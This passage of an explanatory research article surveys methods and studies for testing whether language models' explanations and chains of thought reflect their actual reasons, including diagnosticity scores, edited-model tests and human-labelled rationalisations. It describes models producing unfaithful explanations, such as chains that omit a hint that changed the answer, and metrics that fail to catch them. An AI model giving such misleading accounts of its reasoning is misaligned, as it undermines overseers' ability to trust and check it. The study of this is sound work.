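With three yes-or-no facts, there are only eight kinds of applicant, so a researcher can test them all and rule out any influence of income.

The postcode explainer is harder to catch because its explanation is correct for this applicant. It fails most clearly in step 7, where it still cites a listed postcode for an applicant who has only a guarantor.

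An explainer can also have causal access to the actual reason and still be wrong about it. Suppose it writes "income is sufficient and the area is pleasant" for applicants approved because their postcode is listed, and "income is sufficient and the family is supportive" for those approved because they have a guarantor. The explanation changes with the actual reason while the decision stays the same, so the reason influences the explanation directly, even though it attributes every approval to income.

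Even if a language model's explanation E changes correctly, E may not draw on the internal state that produced D. The model could have reread the application when it wrote E. To find out, a researcher has to change that internal state and leave the application unchanged.

### Testing the test

The procedure gives the right results for the lending model, but we knew that model's reasons in advance. A procedure that works on a rule with two conditions might fail on a language model. We therefore need to try it on language models whose reasons we also know, and check whether it scores faithful and unfaithful explanations differently.

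Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such cases by editing what a model treats as fact. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of the model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. Since the answer is the same, a metric cannot identify the faithful explanation just by checking whether an explanation fits the answer.

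They then measure how often a metric prefers the faithful explanation:

Diagnosticity = (W + ½T) / N

A metric's diagnosticity is the fraction of explanation pairs in which it scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one, with each tie counted as half. If a metric scores the faithful explanation higher in 60 of 100 pairs, lower in 20 and the same in 20, its diagnosticity is 0.70. Random scores would give about 0.5.

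Zaman and Srivastava compared six metrics, including CC-SHAP and a form of simulatability with a smaller model as the observer. The other four alter the explanation and measure how far the model's score for its answer falls. Early Answering cuts the explanation short, Filler Tokens replaces it with dots, Adding Mistakes inserts errors, and Paraphrasing rewords it. A large fall counts as a sign of faithfulness, except in Paraphrasing, where a small fall does.

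The tasks were fact-checking, analogies, counting objects of a given type, and questions that take several steps. The table leaves out the analogies, whose results Zaman and Srivastava consider unreliable. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, then for Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 |
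| Simulatability | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 |
| Early Answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 |

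Filler Tokens did best overall and was the only metric that scored significantly above chance (0.5) on every task with both models. Many of the other scores were close to chance. Metrics that record only whether an answer changed did worse than those that measure how much the answer's score changed. For Qwen on fact-checking, a yes-or-no version of Filler Tokens scored 0.500, while the graded version scored 0.828.

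These results don't include tests that insert a word and then check the new explanation. An early version of the study included one, which scored 0.000 because Zaman and Srivastava at the time counted ties as failures. They left such tests out of the published version because the tests make the model write a new explanation, so the prepared pair no longer applies. Phi-CCT doesn't fit the method either, since it gives one score for a whole dataset rather than one for each explanation. Diagnosticity therefore cannot yet show how well these tests, or the plain dependence test, work.

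### Is an edited model a fair stand-in?

Most of the edits did not alter the network itself. Zaman and Srivastava put the new fact at the start of the prompt and told the model to use it. A faithful explanation agrees with that line, while an unfaithful one contradicts it, and this may be what Filler Tokens detects. Its score for an explanation is

P(answer | explanation) − P(answer | dots)

The second term is nearly the same for both explanations in a pair, because dots replace both. The metric therefore ranks the explanations mainly by how confident each makes the model in its answer. A model could easily be more confident when the explanation agrees with the prompt. In ordinary use, no line in the prompt states the actual reason, and a persuasive invented reason might raise the model's confidence more than the true one.

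It is also hard to be sure that an edit worked. In the Rihanna example, a model unaffected by the edit would answer "Yes", so the answer "No" is good evidence that the edit mattered. But one of the counting questions asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, so the correct answer is 2 with or without the edit. Answering correctly therefore doesn't show that the model used the new facts. Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by testing whether the model predicted the faithful explanation better than the unfaithful one. It did for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies.

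The researchers wrote most of the explanations themselves. Scores were generally lower with Qwen's own explanations, but not significantly. For analogies and counting, Qwen's explanations often did not mention the edited facts. Changing the network's parameters instead of the prompt made no significant difference to the scores except on fact-checking, where editing the parameters worked much less well. These checks give the results some support, but an edited model is still a simplified case, because its reason is a single fact that the researcher has stated in advance.

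Another approach uses human judgements. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides chains of thought that people have labelled as faithful or unfaithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used these labels to check a metric that removes steps from a chain and measures how much the probability of the answer changes. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, the metric scored the faithful one higher only about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. Among chains that ended in correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for those labelled faithful and 0.405 for those labelled as rationalisations.

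Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas the answer may depend more on the text when that text is a rationalisation. One would expect this weakness in a metric that gives text a higher score for supporting the answer. Human labels are not conclusive, since Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people cannot see a model's reasoning. However, the metric's scores were also in the wrong direction on cases where a hint had changed the answer and the chain of thought did not mention the hint. The labels in those cases came from an intervention rather than from people's impressions of the text.

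Angdembay and colleagues also found that 69 per cent of the chains labelled unfaithful ended in wrong answers, so a detector could do fairly well just by identifying wrong answers. Checking only whether the answer was wrong distinguished unfaithful from faithful chains better than any of the purpose-built metrics, with a score of 0.696 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, did better still, but its score fell from 0.830 on correct answers to 0.679 on wrong ones. A study of a new test should report results for correct and wrong answers separately.

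A test that succeeds on one kind of constructed unfaithful explanation may fail on naturally occurring ones, so validation should use several kinds. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes to recognise chains that models had written after being told to pick an answer first and then justify it. These probes did not work on the human-labelled cases. Probes trained on cases where a hint had secretly changed the answer did work on the human-labelled cases, for some models and datasets.

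### How existing tests compare

The table shows how far the main kinds of test meet these requirements. Some studies go further than others of the same kind.

| Requirement | Plain dependence test | Inserted words | Concept edits | Predicting new decisions | Edited reasoning text | Fixed answer, changed cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare E with a known cause of D | no | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes |
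| Look for omitted causes | no | inserted word only | yes | partly | no | cue only |
| Change redundant causes together | no | no | no | partly | partly | no |
| Vary the level of detail | no | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Vary values and circumstances | no | no | partly | partly | no | no |
| Keep D the same and change the reason | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Allow for random sampling | no | partly | yes | partly | partly | partly |
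| Use a matched null | no | in one study | no | no | in one study | yes |

Concept edits meet most of the requirements for accuracy, but they do not rule out a decision-only explainer that happens to cite the right concept. Eftekharizadeh's experiment, in the last column, addresses that problem directly but examines only one cue. Hao and colleagues came close to the same comparison when they gave models two different reasons for leaving Einstein out of a list. Combining the designs would be more useful than choosing one. A researcher could use concept edits to find out which concepts affect the decision, then look for pairs of cases where different concepts lead to the same decision.

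Agreement among existing metrics would be another reason for confidence, but there is little of it. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers trained models to score better on particular metrics. Among the metrics that work through a model's context, training that raised the score on one did not always raise the scores on the others.

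### Cost, unnatural inputs and the choice of variables

A full test can require many runs. A prompt with 20 yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 possible combinations. Changing the facts one at a time and in pairs takes only 211 versions, including the original. At 50 runs per version, explaining one decision would still take 10,550 runs, and the test could miss a case with three redundant causes. Joshi and colleagues also count the work of having people interpret the outputs.

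Automation reduces this work. Anthropic describes an automatic pipeline called CHIVE, which works like the AI agent in the study by Karvonen and colleagues. Some internal tests also take little compute. Wang and colleagues' method removes concepts shared by the reasoning and the answer, and it needs only a fixed number of passes through the network for each case. But it tests for something narrower and requires access to the network. A researcher can also start with the cited reason and test further only when the stakes justify it. The work involved is a good reason to test only a sample of decisions thoroughly, but it doesn't make a less thorough test more informative.

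Editing can also produce inputs unlike any the model would normally receive, which is why Mayne and colleagues object to random word insertions. They also describe a "vanishing signal problem" that makes earlier metrics unsuitable for the most capable models. When insertions rarely change a model's answers, the metrics have little to measure. For Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, insertions changed the answer only 1.4 per cent of the time.

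Zaman and Srivastava found some evidence that unnatural text weakens a test. The Filler Tokens test originally replaced every character of an explanation with three dots. When Zaman and Srivastava instead replaced the whole explanation with a single set of three dots, diagnosticity improved on every task except counting, where it stayed about the same. If unnatural text itself changes the decision, an equally unnatural matched null should show this.

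Choosing the variables is a harder problem, because a researcher can test only the causes that someone has thought of. Joshi and colleagues point out that we cannot test whether a text's sentiment matters separately from its topic unless one changes without the other. In the lending example, suppose that every listed postcode is north of a river and every unlisted one is south of it. An explanation that cites the list and one that cites the river then make the same predictions about every applicant. To tell them apart, the researcher must add a southern postcode to the list or remove a northern one. A network might also use a distinction that people have no word for, in which case even the best available explanation would be approximate. The practical remedy is to publish the tested variables with the result, so that others can see which rival explanations have not been ruled out.

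### Do faithfulness tests suit self-explanations at all?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing methods for evaluating faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of themselves. They focus on the prediction assumption and two others that Jacovi and Goldberg identified as underlying these methods. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that the parts contribute independently of one another.

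Language models pose problems for all three. A model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Removing a comma can change an answer, so it is unclear which inputs count as similar. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, it may still label a text as positive or negative after a researcher removes every word that expressed a feeling. Edits can also cause the model to refuse to answer, and synthetic text can contain patterns that a model exploits.

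These objections are strong against tests that change one thing, run the model once and treat any difference as meaningful, but weaker against testing in general. The lending examples violate the same assumptions, even though we know exactly why each lender made its decision. The two lenders that check in opposite orders violate the model assumption, two applicants approved for different reasons violate the prediction assumption, and an applicant who meets both requirements violates the linearity assumption. In each case, a suitable experiment can still find the actual reason, by intervening inside the system if necessary.

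The procedure also uses repeated runs to measure how much a model's answers vary by chance, and harmless punctuation changes, as matched nulls, to measure how sensitive the model is to wording. If a model gives the same answer after the cited words are removed, Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that this can be evidence of unfaithfulness. Before concluding that the explanation is unfaithful, a researcher should check whether other words or the model's background knowledge could also have produced the answer.

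Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that asking for an explanation can change the decision. A researcher should therefore record decisions with and without a request for an explanation. If the decisions differ, the explanation may describe a decision that the model would not have made without the request.

They propose paying more attention to whether explanations help people make good decisions. For instance, a model could give a doctor arguments for and against a diagnosis, which can be worth considering even if nobody claims that they describe the model's reasoning. Faithfulness still needs to be tested, because they also accept that it is not safe to act on an unfaithful explanation.

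### What weaker evidence can support

Few researchers will be able to carry out every step, but partial evidence can support a more limited claim. Joshi and colleagues distinguish claims about associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Evidence for one kind of claim does not by itself justify a claim of the next kind.

An explanation of one applicant's refusal concerns a single case, so an average effect over thousands of applicants does not verify it. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, a researcher can rerun the application with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes. If its outputs vary, repeated runs can show how much the fact changed the applicant's chance of approval, but not whether that refusal would have become an approval.

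Overwriting the decision can show that it influences the explanation. When an inserted word changes the decision and the explanation cites that word as the reason, the explanation correctly identifies one cause of the decision in that prompt. When explanations help observers predict decisions in new cases, people can use them to make predictions in cases like those in the study, even if nobody knows how the model produced the explanations.

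A researcher who reports that an explanation is unfaithful should state the definition of faithfulness used, because an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be unfaithful under one definition and only incomplete under another. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* recommends supplementing hint tests with other methods, such as causal mediation, which traces how an influence reaches the answer.

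How much evidence is enough depends on what someone will do with the explanation. A programmer looking for a bug may need only one possible cause worth investigating, and can test it by trying a fix. A creditor who must state the principal reasons for refusing a loan needs more evidence, and should at least check that changing the cited fact would have made a difference and that the explanation has not left out a fact that mattered more.
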